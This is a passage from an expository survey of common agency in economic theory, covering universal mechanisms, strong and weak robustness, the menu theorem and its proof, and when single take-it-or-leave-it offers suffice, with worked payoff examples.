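Each round of questions enlarges the set of messages. Epstein and Peters proved that these enlargements converge to a limit, a result Martimort and Stole call a "remarkable contribution". The limit yields a language T, and the agent reports a pair (θ, t), where θ is his ordinary type and t is a description from T. A universal mechanism assigns an action to every such report, or to every combination of reports if there are several agents. Each description t stands for a mechanism of this kind, so the agent can use T to describe mechanisms whose own messages include descriptions from T.

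This is consistent with the counting argument because, in Pommey's account, different descriptions must stand for different mechanisms, but not every function from reports to actions needs a description.

Peters's 1999 paper makes the theory workable partly by assuming that the message sets are compact metric spaces, and it usually assumes the same of the set of mechanisms. A metric space has a distance between any two elements. If it is also compact, a finite list of elements can approximate all the others to any given accuracy, and sequences whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another have limits in the space. A compact metric space never has more elements than there are real numbers, so it cannot contain every function from an interval of messages to two actions.

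Peters also assumes that the agent always has a best response. This rules out a seller who promises to trade with whoever names the largest integer, since a buyer could always do better by naming a larger one.

Under suitable conditions, any particular model of competition can be embedded in the universal set, which means that each of its mechanisms has a counterpart there that leads to the same outcomes. If sellers can only post prices, for example, the counterpart of a $5 price is a universal mechanism in which the seller collects the buyer's full report, ignores it and charges $5. In the counterpart of an auction, the seller uses each buyer's report to work out the bid that buyer would have made.

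The agent reports truthfully in the universal mechanisms, so a form of the revelation principle holds again. This version covers the outcome (B, B) in Martimort and Stole's A, B, C game, because the two messages that sustained that outcome amount to a truthful report on whether the rival has offered A.

The result applies when principals receive messages from agents but don't send agents private signals. Attar and co-authors later found that such signals can support outcomes that are impossible without them, however rich the agents' messages.

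### The parallel with beliefs about beliefs

Game theorists had already dealt with a similar regress. A player's best choice may depend on his beliefs about some uncertain fact, his beliefs about his opponent's beliefs about it, and so on. In 1985 Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir built a set of types that covers all these levels, and Peck points to their work as a model for a universal space of mechanisms.

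The construction begins with a player's probabilities for the uncertain fact. The second level gives his joint probabilities for the fact and his opponent's first-level beliefs, and each later level adds the opponent's beliefs from the level before. A type is an infinite sequence of such beliefs in which each level agrees with the ones below it. Each type corresponds to exactly one belief about the fact and the opponent's type. The types thus describe beliefs about types, much as the descriptions in T describe mechanisms that use T.

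The counting argument does not rule this out, even though each player's types must cover all beliefs about the other player's types. The probability distributions over a compact metric space themselves form a compact metric space, so there are never more of them than there are real numbers.

Epstein had also published, with Tan Wang in 1996, a version of the construction that does not require beliefs to be probabilities. In *Universality of the Epstein-Wang type structure*, Chen (2010) proves that every suitably regular model of types can be embedded in this version, and that it is unique apart from relabellings that preserve which types are close to each other. Particular models of competition can be embedded in the universal set of mechanisms in the same way.

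Common agency differs in an important way from the theory of beliefs, where the uncertain facts are fixed before anyone acts. The agent's information is about offers that the principals choose during the game, so his type depends partly on their behaviour.

### Strong robustness

The revelation principle guarantees that a single principal cannot gain by replacing her best direct mechanism with a more complicated one. An economist who studies several sellers would like a similar guarantee that an equilibrium in which they post prices would survive if they could also hold auctions or ask buyers about each other's offers.

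Peters's definition of strong robustness makes this question precise. The definition starts with a set of mechanisms Γ, an equilibrium in which principals choose from Γ, and the continuation equilibrium that describes the agent's responses. An extension consists of a larger set of mechanisms Γ′, which includes counterparts of those in Γ, and a new continuation equilibrium. The agent must respond as before when all offers come from Γ, but if any offer is new, he may respond in any way optimal for him. The original equilibrium is strongly robust if it remains an equilibrium in every extension in which Γ′ is a compact metric space.

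Peters gives an example that fails this test. Two sellers each have actions A, B and C, and a buyer is equally likely to be of type θ₁ or type θ₂. Contracts cannot include lotteries. The table shows only the combinations of A and C, with the payoffs of seller 1, seller 2 and the buyer in that order:

| Actions of sellers 1 and 2 | Buyer is θ₁ | Buyer is θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 3 |
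| A and C | −1, 5, 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| C and A | 5, −1, 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| C and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Suppose both sellers let the buyer choose between A and C. In one equilibrium, type θ₂ takes A from both, while type θ₁ tosses a coin to decide which seller provides A and which provides C. Each seller then gets 3 from type θ₂ and 2 on average from type θ₁, for an expected payoff of 2.5. Peters finds that neither seller can gain by changing the set of actions she offers.

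If the sellers can also use ordinary direct mechanisms, seller 1 can ask for the buyer's type and commit to C if he reports θ₁ and A if he reports θ₂. The buyer has the same two options as before, but he may respond differently. If he tells the truth, type θ₁ gets C from seller 1 and takes A from seller 2, so seller 1 gets 5 from type θ₁ and 3 from type θ₂. Her expected payoff rises to 4, so the old equilibrium is no longer an equilibrium. If the buyer always reports θ₂ to seller 1, type θ₁ gets A from her and takes C from seller 2. Seller 1's expected payoff is then only 1, so she has no reason to deviate.

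Both responses are optimal for the buyer, who gets 3 either way. Because one of them makes the deviation profitable, the equilibrium is not strongly robust. (It does have a weaker property that all equilibria in menus share: for each enlargement, some optimal response preserves it.)

Epstein and Peters's second main result is that equilibria in the universal set survive any further enlargement of the mechanisms available. The universal set has to be very large for this to hold because, as the example shows, the agent may respond differently to the same options when a principal presents them differently. Peters concludes that the set must be at least as large as the set of all menus together with all their continuation equilibria.

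Han (2021), in *Robust Equilibria in General Competing Mechanism Games*, explains that strong robustness requires a principal to be unable to gain from a deviation in any continuation equilibrium that might follow it. An ordinary perfect Bayesian equilibrium requires only that she not gain in one of them.

Han proposes an intermediate standard for models with three or more agents. It fixes how the agents deal with the other principals after a deviation, but allows any optimal way of dealing with the deviator. Under this standard, if type θ₁ responds to seller 1's deviation by taking C from seller 2, his only optimal choice is to get A from seller 1, so she cannot gain. Han shows that his standard is equivalent to strong robustness if each agent's payoff is a sum of separate terms, one for each principal's action, and no principal cares what the others do. Peters's example meets neither condition.

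Peters (2011), in *On the Revelation Principle and Reciprocal Mechanisms in Competing Mechanism Games*, reports that equilibria in which sellers ask only for ordinary types typically remain equilibria when sellers can use much more sophisticated mechanisms. These include the equilibria McAfee found in his model of competing auctions. On this account, the main problem with ordinary direct mechanisms is that they leave out other equilibria.

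### Why the restored principle is hard to use

A seller who faces two types of buyer and no rival has to find only two packages, one for each type. With a rival, a universal mechanism would require her to specify a package for every combination of a type and a description of the rival's mechanism. Each description can be an infinite sequence, so the set of possible reports is infinite-dimensional even if there are only two ordinary types.

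Her calculation also depended on knowing that the two types were equally likely. She cannot take the probabilities of universal types as given, because the agent's market information depends on the rivals' offers, which are part of the equilibrium she is trying to find. The value of the agent's outside option depends on those offers too. Peters therefore regards the usual constraints, that no type gains by lying or by staying away, as circular in this setting.

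In 2011 Peters called McAfee's idea of redefining the agent's type "right, but unusable", a judgement that carries some weight because he helped to develop the idea. Martimort and Stole also found the universal type space hard to work out in applications and unsuited to optimisation with simple incentive constraints. Pavan and Calzolari add that each enlargement of the messages makes the mechanisms harder to describe and use.

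The construction still helps explain how competition works when agents can report on rivals. A principal can commit to punish particular deviations by a rival if the agent can identify the rival's mechanism and has a reason to report the deviations truthfully. The threat of punishment can help sellers keep prices high. Peters compares the result to a repeated game, in which players can respond to each other's past behaviour, although here the principals make their offers only once.

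Sellers can also learn about rival offers without a universal language. In his survey, Peters describes looking at a $689 desktop computer on Amazon. The page offered a two-year warranty for $77.99. When he left the box unticked and went to the cart, he could add two-year cover for $56.99. A customer who ignores the first offer may have seen a cheaper warranty elsewhere, or may not want one. His choice therefore gives the seller some information about the market, even though he has only chosen between options and not described other shops' prices. The menu theorem shows that in common agency, a model in which the agent only makes choices of this kind can reproduce every equilibrium outcome.

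## 1999–2002: the menu theorem and its proof

A principal can use the agent's information without asking him for it. She lists every contract she might want to give him, whatever his type and whatever her rivals have offered, and lets him choose. The intuition, as Han and Xiong (2023) explain in *Common Agency with Non-Delegation or Imperfect Commitment*, is that the agent's choice already reveals everything relevant about his type and market information.

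Peters asked whether the universal set of mechanisms becomes simpler when there is only one agent. He circulated his answer in January 1999, and *Econometrica* published it in 2001. Martimort and Stole independently proved a closely related theorem, which appeared in the same journal in 2002. They call it the delegation principle and describe it as an extension of the taxation principle.

### What the theorem states

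Martimort and Stole fix a message space Mᵢ for each principal i. Her mechanism φᵢ assigns a lottery over her contracts to each message (a lottery may put all its weight on one contract). The range of the mechanism is the set of lotteries that the agent can get from it:

Tᵢ = {φᵢ(m) : m ∈ Mᵢ}.

In the corresponding menu game, principal i offers a set of lotteries, called a menu, and the agent picks one lottery from it. The menu can be the range of any mechanism with message space Mᵢ. If Mᵢ has two messages, for example, the menu contains one or two lotteries. The theorem states that for every equilibrium of the original game, the menu game has an equilibrium in which each type of agent gets the same outcomes with the same probabilities.

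If principals can use any message spaces they like, it is enough to study menus of any size. Martimort and Stole add that a principal never needs more messages than there are lotteries over her contracts. Menus avoid the infinite regress because an agent who picks from a menu doesn't describe any mechanism, and the set of lotteries stays the same however elaborate the rivals' mechanisms are.

Pavan and Calzolari state the theorem more concisely. Let Γᴹ be the game in which principals can offer any menu. Another game Γ is an enlargement of Γᴹ if every menu has a counterpart among the mechanisms in Γ and every mechanism in Γ has a compact range. If Γ is an enlargement of Γᴹ, some equilibrium of Γ produces a given outcome if and only if some equilibrium of Γᴹ does. An outcome here is a rule that gives the probabilities of the principals' and the agent's actions for each type. Compactness rules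 out menus with no best choice, such as one that offers the agent any payment below $10 but not $10 itself.

If Γ does not include all menus, it can have equilibria that Γᴹ lacks. In Martimort and Stole's A, B, C game, principals who could only commit to single actions had an equilibrium in which each randomised over A, B and C with probabilities 1/12, 5/12 and ½, and had an expected payoff of 5/12. If principal 1 can offer the menu {B, C} instead, the agent takes C from her when her rival has chosen A, and she gets 5. He takes B when the rival has chosen B, and she gets 1. She gets 0 when the rival has chosen C. Her expected payoff doubles to 5/6, so the original strategies are no longer an equilibrium. The theorem still covers the original equilibrium, but only as an equilibrium of a menu game in which every menu contains a single action. In such cases, Pavan and Calzolari limit the menus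 to those that the principals could have offered in the original game.

### What a menu contains

The items on a menu have to be as rich as whatever the principal could have arranged through a mechanism:

| Setting | An item on the menu |
|---|---|
| No lotteries, and the agent takes no action of his own | An action, such as supplying a quantity at a price |
| Lotteries, and the agent takes no action of his own | A lottery over the principal's actions |
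| The principal can reward the agent's effort or decision | A contract that fixes her action for each thing he might do |
| She can randomise, and he acts after hearing from her | A lottery over pairs, each with a contract and a message to him |

*Screening Under Competition* (2026) models competing firms with the simplest kind of menu and relies on the theorem to justify this. Each firm posts a compact set of (allocation, payment) pairs, with allocations between 0 and 1. Every menu must include (0, 0) so that the agent can walk away.

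Peters points out that in Bernheim and Whinston's menu auctions, each principal must offer a choice of several reward schedules to reproduce all the equilibria that arise with more complex mechanisms. For example, a trade association might let a minister choose between a schedule that rewards only a high tariff and one that pays less but also rewards a moderate tariff.

Messages matter when the agent has to act without knowing what a principal has done. Suppose a foundation will fund a researcher's project with probability one half, and he must decide how much to prepare before any money arrives. He will prepare differently if the foundation tells him the result of the draw, so two offers with the same odds but different announcements are different items. Peters defines an item as a joint probability distribution over the principal's actions and her messages, where each message gives the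 probability that she has taken each action. He also requires the messages to be accurate, so if a message gives a 70 per cent probability of funding, the true probability given that message must be 70 per cent. The principal loses nothing from this requirement, because an agent who knows the joint distribution can correct a misleading message himself.

Most applications use simpler menus. Peters notes that even a standard price schedule leaves out lotteries and messages, although a principal may gain from random contracts if the agent is risk-averse. Pavan and Calzolari add that lotteries can be essential even in equilibria where nobody randomises over offers or messages. Lotteries make the agent uncertain about how the principals will respond to his effort, which can sustain effort levels that deterministic contracts cannot.

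The theorem assumes that a principal commits fully to her mechanism and that she has no choices left after the agent sends a message. Han and Xiong show that the theorem can fail if either assumption is false.

### The proof

Peters calls the proof mathematically trivial but complex. The complications arise because many different mechanisms can have the same range.

The proof starts with an equilibrium in which the principals use arbitrary mechanisms, and replaces each mechanism φᵢ with its range Tᵢ, offered as a menu. The agent can now choose directly any contract he could previously get by sending a message, and no others, so the combinations of contracts available to him are the same as before. If no two mechanisms had the same range, the agent could pick from each menu the contract he used to get by sending a message, and the proof would be almost complete.

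Martimort and Stole illustrate the complication with a contract that a principal could write in English or in French. Suppose she uses English with probability 2/3 and French with probability 1/3, and each version lets the agent choose between x and y. Both versions become the menu {x, y}, so she offers that menu with probability 1. In general, the probability that a principal offers a menu is the total probability of all her equilibrium mechanisms with that range.

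Suppose a principal offers the English version with probability 2/3 and the French one with probability 1/3, and the agent takes x from the English version and y from the French one. In the menu game, his choice can no longer depend on the language, but he can reproduce the same distribution of outcomes by taking x with probability 2/3 and y with probability 1/3. When several principals randomise, he must average over combinations of mechanisms. For example, suppose two principals each choose a language by tossing a coin, and the agent takes x from both if the languages match and y from both if they differ. In the menu game, he should take x from both or y from both, each with probability 1/2. If he randomised separately for each principal, he would take x from one and y from the other half the time, which never happened in the original game.

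The general rule, for finitely many mechanisms, is

s(t | θ, T) = Σ w(φ) · s(t | θ, φ).

Here T = (T₁, …, Tₙ) is the collection of menus, and the sum covers every collection of equilibrium mechanisms φ = (φ₁, …, φₙ) with those ranges. The term s(t | θ, φ) is the probability that type θ obtained the combination of items t when facing φ. The weight w(φ) is the probability that the principals offered φ, given that their mechanisms had the ranges T. If the agent also takes a hidden action, Peters averages the agent's effort in the same way for each combination of items and messages.

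The agent also has no reason to behave differently. His payoff depends on the contracts he gets, not on the messages he uses to get them. All the mechanisms in a group offer him the same combinations, so each type's best available payoff is the same under all of them. Every choice in the average gives him this payoff, so the average does too.

The last step is to check that no principal gains by changing her menu. If a principal switches to a menu that she already offers with some probability, her expected payoff stays the same, because all the mechanisms she used in the original equilibrium earned her the same expected payoff, and the corresponding menus earn her that payoff too.

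If she instead offers a menu T′ that was not the range of any of her equilibrium mechanisms, we choose any available mechanism with range T′ and have the agent respond as he would have responded to that mechanism. She then earns what that mechanism would have earned her in the original game, which cannot exceed her equilibrium payoff. When he responds, the agent must still average over the other principals' mechanisms. If he acted as though a rival had used one particular mechanism for certain, the deviation might earn her more than it could have in the original game.

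The proof relies on there being only one agent. A single agent offered the same options in two forms may choose differently, but the best payoff he can get is the same. When there are two agents, a mechanism sets up a game between them. Suppose each gets 2 if both send the message X, 1 if both send Y and 0 if their messages differ. Then both sending X and both sending Y are equilibria. The agents might play the first when the mechanism is in English and the second when it is in French, so their payoffs would depend on the presentation.

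Averaging fails too. If each agent independently sends X half the time, X gives either agent 1 on average and Y only ½, so he would do better to always send X. As Peters points out, a principal who told the agents which equilibrium to play would have to make her instructions depend on the other principals' instructions, and the infinite regress would return.

### The same options in a different form

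The example that Peters used to show that an equilibrium may fail to be strongly robust also shows what the theorem preserves. It has two sellers and a buyer of two equally likely types, and contracts cannot include lotteries. With action B included, the payoffs of seller 1, seller 2 and the buyer are:

| Actions of sellers 1 and 2 | Buyer is θ₁ | Buyer is θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 3 |
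| A and B | 2, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| A and C | −1, 5, 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| B and A | 0, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| B and B | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| C and A | 5, −1, 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| C and B | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| C and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

In the equilibrium, both sellers offer {A, C}. Type θ₂ takes A from both, and type θ₁ tosses a coin to decide which seller provides C. Each seller's expected payoff is 2.5.

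Seller 1 could offer any of seven menus. If seller 2 keeps offering {A, C}, the results are:

| Seller 1 offers | Type θ₁ takes from 1 and 2 | Type θ₂ takes from 1 and 2 | Seller 1 expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} or {A, B} | A and C | A and A | 1 |
| {B} | B and A | B, and A or C | 0 |
| {C} or {B, C} | C and A | B or C, and A or C | 2.5 |
| {A, C} or {A, B, C} | A and C, or C and A | A and A | 2.5 if he tosses a fair coin |

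Type θ₂ can take B only if it is on the menu, and he gets 0 from every combination in the second and third rows. If seller 1 removes A, she gets 5 from type θ₁ for certain instead of 2 on average, but she loses the 3 she was getting from type θ₂, so the gain and the loss cancel.

In equilibrium, type θ₁ must be equally likely to take C from either seller when both offer {A, C}. Let q be the probability that it takes C from seller 1. Seller 1's expected payoff is then 3q + 1, and seller 2's is 3(1 − q) + 1. Either seller can secure 2.5 by offering only C, so seller 1 would switch to that offer if q were below ½, and seller 2 would if q were above ½.

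Peters notes that the equilibrium would not survive if contracts could include lotteries. Suppose seller 1 offers a choice between C and a lottery that gives A with probability 99 per cent and C otherwise. Type θ₁ now gets 3 by taking C from seller 1 and A from seller 2, but only 2.97 by taking the lottery and C from seller 2, so he is no longer indifferent and takes C from seller 1. Type θ₂ takes the lottery and combines it with A. Seller 1 expects ½ × 5 + ½ × 2.97 = 3.985, well above 2.5. Pavan and Calzolari similarly doubt the importance of equilibria that depend on an agent's indifference, because when principals can offer every menu, including menus of lotteries, one of them can usually break the tie in her own favour.

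We now return to contracts without lotteries and allow the sellers to use direct mechanisms as well as menus. The direct mechanism that gives C for a report of θ₁ and A for a report of θ₂ has the range {A, C}. As before, seller 1 earns 4 from it if the buyer reports truthfully, which breaks the equilibrium, but only 1 if the buyer always reports θ₂.

Suppose the buyer would respond in the second way. Seller 1 then earns 2.5 from the menu {A, C} and 1 from the direct mechanism, even though the two have the same range. The proof assigns both to the menu {A, C}, but because she never uses the direct mechanism in equilibrium, the buyer's response to it doesn't enter the average. A deviation to the direct mechanism, which would have earned her 1, therefore earns her 2.5 in the menu game. Turning mechanisms into menus can change what a deviation earns, but it cannot raise it above her equilibrium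 payoff.

Menus are not universal in Epstein and Peters's sense. Their construction gives every mechanism a counterpart with the same payoffs, whether or not any principal uses that mechanism in equilibrium. Menus preserve the principals' payoffs only for mechanisms used in equilibrium, because one menu may represent several mechanisms that draw different responses from the agent.

### Weak robustness

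Equilibria in menus have a weaker property, which Peters calls weak robustness. An equilibrium is weakly robust if, whenever principals gain access to additional mechanisms, at least one of the agent's optimal ways of responding to them preserves the equilibrium. Strong robustness requires all of them to preserve it. Both definitions require the enlarged set of mechanisms to be a compact metric space.

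Peters proves that every equilibrium of the game with all menus is weakly robust. When a principal offers a new mechanism, the agent works out its range and sends the messages that lead to what he would choose from a menu with the same contents. This is optimal for him because the same combinations are available under the mechanism and the menu. The principal therefore earns exactly what she would have earned from the menu, which she could already offer. In the example, a buyer of type θ₁ who faces seller 1's direct mechanism tosses his coin as before and reports θ₁ or θ₂ accordingly, so seller 1 gets 2.5.

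This argument also proves the other half of Pavan and Calzolari's version of the theorem. Replacing mechanisms with their ranges turns any equilibrium of an enlarged game into an equilibrium in menus, and weak robustness implies the converse, that any equilibrium in menus corresponds to an equilibrium of the enlarged game.

Weak robustness guarantees only that the agent could respond in a way that preserves the equilibrium. In the example, the equilibrium breaks if the agent honestly reports its type, which is a natural response to being asked for it. Martimort and Stole concede that their result is unsatisfactory for anyone who thinks communication helps determine which equilibrium people play. They write that universal message spaces may be more appealing in that case.

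### Why a principal cannot just add a recommendation

Seller 1 might try to remove the ambiguity by telling the buyer how to choose from her menu. Myerson used such recommendations for models with one principal, who tells the agent what to do and makes sure he wants to comply.

Suppose seller 1 offers {A, C} and recommends C for type θ₁ and A for type θ₂. If seller 2 also offers {A, C}, both types are willing to follow this advice. But if seller 2 offers only C, type θ₁ gets 0 by following the advice and 3 by taking A from seller 1 instead. So a recommendation that type θ₁ would always follow has to depend on what seller 2 has offered.

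Seller 1's recommendation also has to depend on seller 2's, which in turn has to depend on seller 1's. If both sellers advise type θ₁ to take C from them, a buyer who obeys both gets C twice and ends up with 0. As Peters explains, the right recommendation depends on the agent's full type, including his market information, so writing it down is as hard as describing a universal set of mechanisms. Peters's own menus avoid this problem because their messages describe to the agent only what the principal herself is likely to have done, and she needs no information about her rivals for that.

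### Why this is not a revelation principle

With one principal, the revelation principle limits the contracts she needs to one for each type and specifies that the agent reports his type truthfully. The menu theorem does neither. Pavan and Calzolari point out that it doesn't indicate which contracts the agent selects from the menus or allow an economist to restrict attention to a particular set of menus. Feng similarly notes that proving menus suffice does not identify the menus that principals will offer in equilibrium.

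To see how much remains to be worked out, suppose a principal has ten possible contracts, the agent has two possible types, and there are no lotteries:

| What the principal can choose | Number of possibilities |
|---|---|
| A single contract | 10 |
| A direct mechanism | 10² = 100 |
| A mechanism with ten messages | 10¹⁰ = 10 billion |
| A non-empty menu | 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 |

Ten messages are enough to offer any of the 1,023 menus, so the theorem lets an economist study those menus instead of ten billion mechanisms. The revelation principle would leave only 55 menus, because the 100 direct mechanisms have 55 different ranges: 10 with one contract and 45 with two. The other 968 menus contain at least three contracts, more than two types could use in an equilibrium without randomising. An economist could ignore these larger menus if there were one principal, but any of them may matter in common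 agency, because a contract that neither type chooses can still deter a rival.

The agent's strategy is even larger. If two principals each have 1,023 menus, there are 1,046,529 pairs of menus they could offer, and an equilibrium must specify what each type of agent would choose from every pair.

Once lotteries are allowed, the number of menus is infinite. Even with two contracts, a lottery is defined by the probability of the first contract, and a menu can be any set of such probabilities. Piaser (2007), in *Direct Mechanisms, Menus and Latent Contracts*, observes that menus therefore remain hard to handle. Economists usually make their models tractable by adding assumptions, for example that price schedules are continuous or differentiable, and he thinks this probably makes the results less general.

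An economist can safely ignore any contract that every type would always reject in favour of another on the same menu. Suppose the ten contracts are five quantities, each at a high or a low price, and the buyer always prefers to pay less. A menu that offers the same quantity at both prices is equivalent to one that offers it only at the low price. For each quantity, the seller can then offer the low price, offer the high price or not sell it, which leaves 3⁵ − 1 = 242 menus instead of 1,023. Martimort and Stole use this reasoning to show that competition between sellers with arbitrary deterministic mechanisms is equivalent to competition in price schedules. Earlier papers had assumed that sellers offered price schedules, and the theorem showed that this assumption had not excluded any equilibrium outcomes possible with deterministic mechanisms.

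In a simple enough game, the theorem can lead to a complete solution. Martimort and Stole give an example with two wholesalers and a retailer. Each wholesaler i controls an action dᵢ, which is 0 or 1. Demand θ is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and only the retailer observes it. The retailer's payoff is θ(d₁ + d₂), wholesaler 1's is θ(d₁ − d₂), and wholesaler 2's is θ(d₂ − d₁).

A menu in this game is a set of probabilities of choosing action 1. The retailer takes the highest probability on each menu when demand is high and the lowest when it is low. Wholesaler 1's menu doesn't affect what the retailer takes from wholesaler 2, and she and the retailer agree about d₁, so she always does best to include both 0 and 1. If she offered only the probability ½ while her rival offered 0 and 1, her expected payoff would be −½ instead of 0. The same reasoning applies to wholesaler 2. So in every equilibrium,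 both actions are 1 when demand is high and 0 when it is low, the wholesalers earn nothing, and the retailer's expected payoff is 1. By the menu theorem, this holds for every mechanism the wholesalers might use.

### Finding one principal's best response

The revelation principle is still useful in common agency. If the other principals' menus are fixed and known, a principal choosing her best response faces an ordinary problem with one principal and one agent. Her rivals' offers affect her only through the value the agent places on her contracts.

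Martimort and Stole express this value as an indirect utility function. Suppose seller 2 charges P₂(q₂) for the quantity q₂. If type θ buys q₁ from seller 1 for a payment p₁, and then buys whatever suits him best from seller 2, his utility is

Û(q₁, p₁, θ) = max U(q₁, p₁, q₂, P₂(q₂), θ),

where the maximum is over the quantities that seller 2 offers. Seller 1 can now use the standard methods for a single seller, with Û in place of the buyer's original utility.

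Consider again the seller whose units cost her $2 each, and who earned $11.50 by charging $10 for one unit and $19 for two. Suppose a rival now offers a single unit of the same good for $6. If he deals only with the rival, the low type has a surplus of $4 and the high type has a surplus of $9. What each type will pay the first seller is the amount by which her goods raise his utility above that level:

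| Buyer's type | One unit | Two units | Three units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, without the rival | $10 | $11 | $11 |
| Low, with the rival | $6 | $7 | $7 |
| High, without the rival | $15 | $24 | $25 |
| High, with the rival | $9 | $15 | $16 |

For example, a high type who buys one unit from the first seller also buys the rival's unit. His utility before paying the first seller is $24 − $6 = $18, which is $9 more than he gets from the rival alone.

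The seller can charge the low type $6 for one unit. The high type would gain 9 − 6 = $3 from that package, so she must also leave him $3 when he buys two units, which makes their price 15 − 3 = $12. Her expected profit is ½(6 − 2) + ½(12 − 4) = $6. Selling only to the high type would earn her $5.50. If the rival's offer stays the same, no other mechanism can earn her more than $6. But the rival now sells nothing and has a reason to change her price, after which the first seller would have to repeat the calculation. In an equilibrium, the two sellers' menus must be best responses to each other.

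Feng proves a general version of this result for principals who care only about their own contract and the agent's type. A mechanism that is optimal among direct mechanisms is then optimal among all mechanisms, and its range is the menu the principal should offer.

The method needs care when a rival or the agent randomises. If a rival randomises over menus, the agent knows which menu the rival has offered but the principal does not, so the agent has private information beyond his type. In the A, B, C game above, against a rival who randomised over single actions, the best direct mechanism earned 5/12 and the menu {B, C} earned 5/6. Feng notes that when the agent randomises over a rival's menu, a direct mechanism may similarly be unable to match some of the payoffs that a principal could get from other mechanisms.

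The usual convention that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers causes a further difficulty. Under this convention, seller 1's best response to {A, C} in Peters's example is the direct mechanism that earns her 4. But seller 2 could reason the same way, and type θ₁ cannot take C from one seller and A from the other so that both earn 4.

Piaser raises a different objection to how economists have used this method. They often find each principal's best direct mechanism, turn it into a menu and look for menus that are best responses to each other. Such a menu contains only contracts that some type chooses. Piaser proves that any pure-strategy equilibrium of this kind can also arise with ordinary direct mechanisms, so the search misses the additional equilibria that latent contracts make possible.

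## 2000–2011: when single offers are enough, and what unchosen contracts do

In most applied work on common agency, each principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of one contract rather than a menu, as in Bernheim and Whinston's models of 1986. In a draft of May 2000, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2003, Peters asked what economists miss by considering only single offers. He concluded that, as long as nobody randomises, they may miss some equilibria, but those they find usually remain equilibria when principals can offer menus.

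### Equilibria in single offers survive

Suppose the principals know the agent's type. Peters proves that any equilibrium in single offers in which no principal randomises remains an equilibrium when the principals can also offer menus. By his earlier result on weak robustness, it is then also an equilibrium when they can use more complicated mechanisms.

To prove this, he has to specify how the agent responds when one principal replaces her single contract with a menu. The other principals' contracts haven't changed, so the agent can work out which item on the menu is best for him. The agent takes that item and then behaves as if it were the only one on offer. The deviating principal therefore gets exactly what she would have got by offering that item alone, which she could have done in the original game and which would not have made her better off.

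The argument works only if the agent has one type, because different types may choose different items. With several types, even a seller without rivals can gain from a menu. The wine seller in the earlier example earned $11.50 with two packages but could earn at most $10 with one. The argument also works only if the rivals do not randomise, which is why the random equilibrium of the A, B, C game did not survive once a principal could offer a menu.

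The offers must also be simultaneous. Attar, Casamatta and colleagues (2017), in *Contracting Sequentially with Multiple Lenders*, study lenders who approach the same borrower one after another. They find that no equilibrium outcome with single offers remains an equilibrium outcome once the lenders can offer menus.

### When menus add nothing

In his other theorem, Peters gives a "no-externalities" condition under which any equilibrium outcome in menus is also an equilibrium outcome in single offers, provided that neither the principals nor the agent randomise.

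Let yⱼ be principal j's action, y₋ⱼ the actions of the other principals, and e the agent's effort or decision. Attar, Piaser and Porteiro (2007), in *A note on Common Agency models of moral hazard*, state the condition in two parts for the case where principals cannot make their contracts depend on e:

- **Principals:** each principal cares only about her own action and the agent's effort, so Vⱼ(y₁, …, yₙ, e) = Wⱼ(yⱼ, e).
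- **Agent:** every closed set B of principal j's actions contains an action yⱼ such that U(yⱼ, y₋ⱼ, e) ≥ U(y′ⱼ, y₋ⱼ, e) for every y′ⱼ in B, every y₋ⱼ and every e.

In words, the agent has a favourite item on each principal's menu, and it stays his favourite whatever the other principals do and whatever effort he chooses. If he has several types, they must all have the same favourite.

Money is the simplest example. Suppose a trade association offers a minister a choice of two reward schedules. One pays $100 for a high tariff and nothing for a moderate one, and the other pays $70 for a high tariff and $40 for a moderate one. A minister who sets a high tariff will take the first schedule, and one who sets a moderate tariff will take the second. The association can therefore replace the menu with a single schedule that pays $100 for a high tariff and $40 for a moderate one. For each decision,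 the minister receives and the association pays the same amount as before.

The proof replaces each menu with a single contract that gives the agent, for each effort level, what his favourite item on the menu would have given him. Whatever menus the principals offer, this replacement leaves everyone's payoffs unchanged. So a principal who deviates when her rivals offer single contracts gets what the same deviation would have earned against their menus. She cannot gain, because the original menus were an equilibrium.

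Lotteries can violate the condition even when only money is involved. Suppose a buyer wants one unit, and a seller lets him choose between a fixed price of $10 and a coin toss between $5 and $15, whose result he learns before he buys. If the only other seller charges $30, he expects to pay $10 either way. If the other seller charges $10, the coin toss is better for him, because he can buy from her when the toss gives $15, and so pay $7.50 on average. Peters therefore excludes random messages from the principals, and his condition has to hold for whatever lotteries remain.

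*On take it or leave it offers in common agency* (Han 2012) gives a related result for an agent with private information. If the agent's preferences satisfy a strict monotonicity condition, menus and single contracts produce the same set of equilibrium allocations.

In these theorems, a single contract can be quite elaborate. In Peters's framework, a shop's price list, which sets a payment for each quantity the buyer might choose, can be one contract. Martimort and Stole usually treat each quantity and price pair as a separate item, so for them the same list is a menu. Unused quantities on a price list can therefore matter a great deal without contradicting Peters, as they do in the market examples below.

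### Ties and the 2007 correction

In the published article, Peters wrote that his condition holds in most well-known common agency problems. But Attar, Piaser and Porteiro (2007), in *Negotiation and take-it or leave-it in common agency with non-contractible actions*, found an example in which the condition holds and the theorem fails. The theorem can fail when the agent's effort is not fully contractible.

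Their other 2007 paper contains a similar game. The table leaves out two actions that play no part in the argument. Principal 1 chooses b or c, principal 2 chooses A or B, and the agent chooses effort x or y, which no contract can mention. Each cell gives the payoffs of principal 1, principal 2 and the agent:

| | A, effort x | A, effort y | B, effort x | B, effort y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **b** | 4, 1, 1 | 1, 3, 4 | 4, 2, 5 | 1, 1, 4 |
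| **c** | 3, 1, 5 | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 2, 5 | 2, 1, 4 |

Both parts of the condition hold. Each principal's payoff depends only on her own action and the agent's effort. For the agent, c is never worse than b, and B is never worse than A.

With single offers, there is no equilibrium in which the principals choose b and B and the agent chooses x, with payoffs of 4, 2 and 5. If principal 1 offers only b, principal 2 can raise her payoff from 2 to 3 by offering A, because the agent then responds with effort y.

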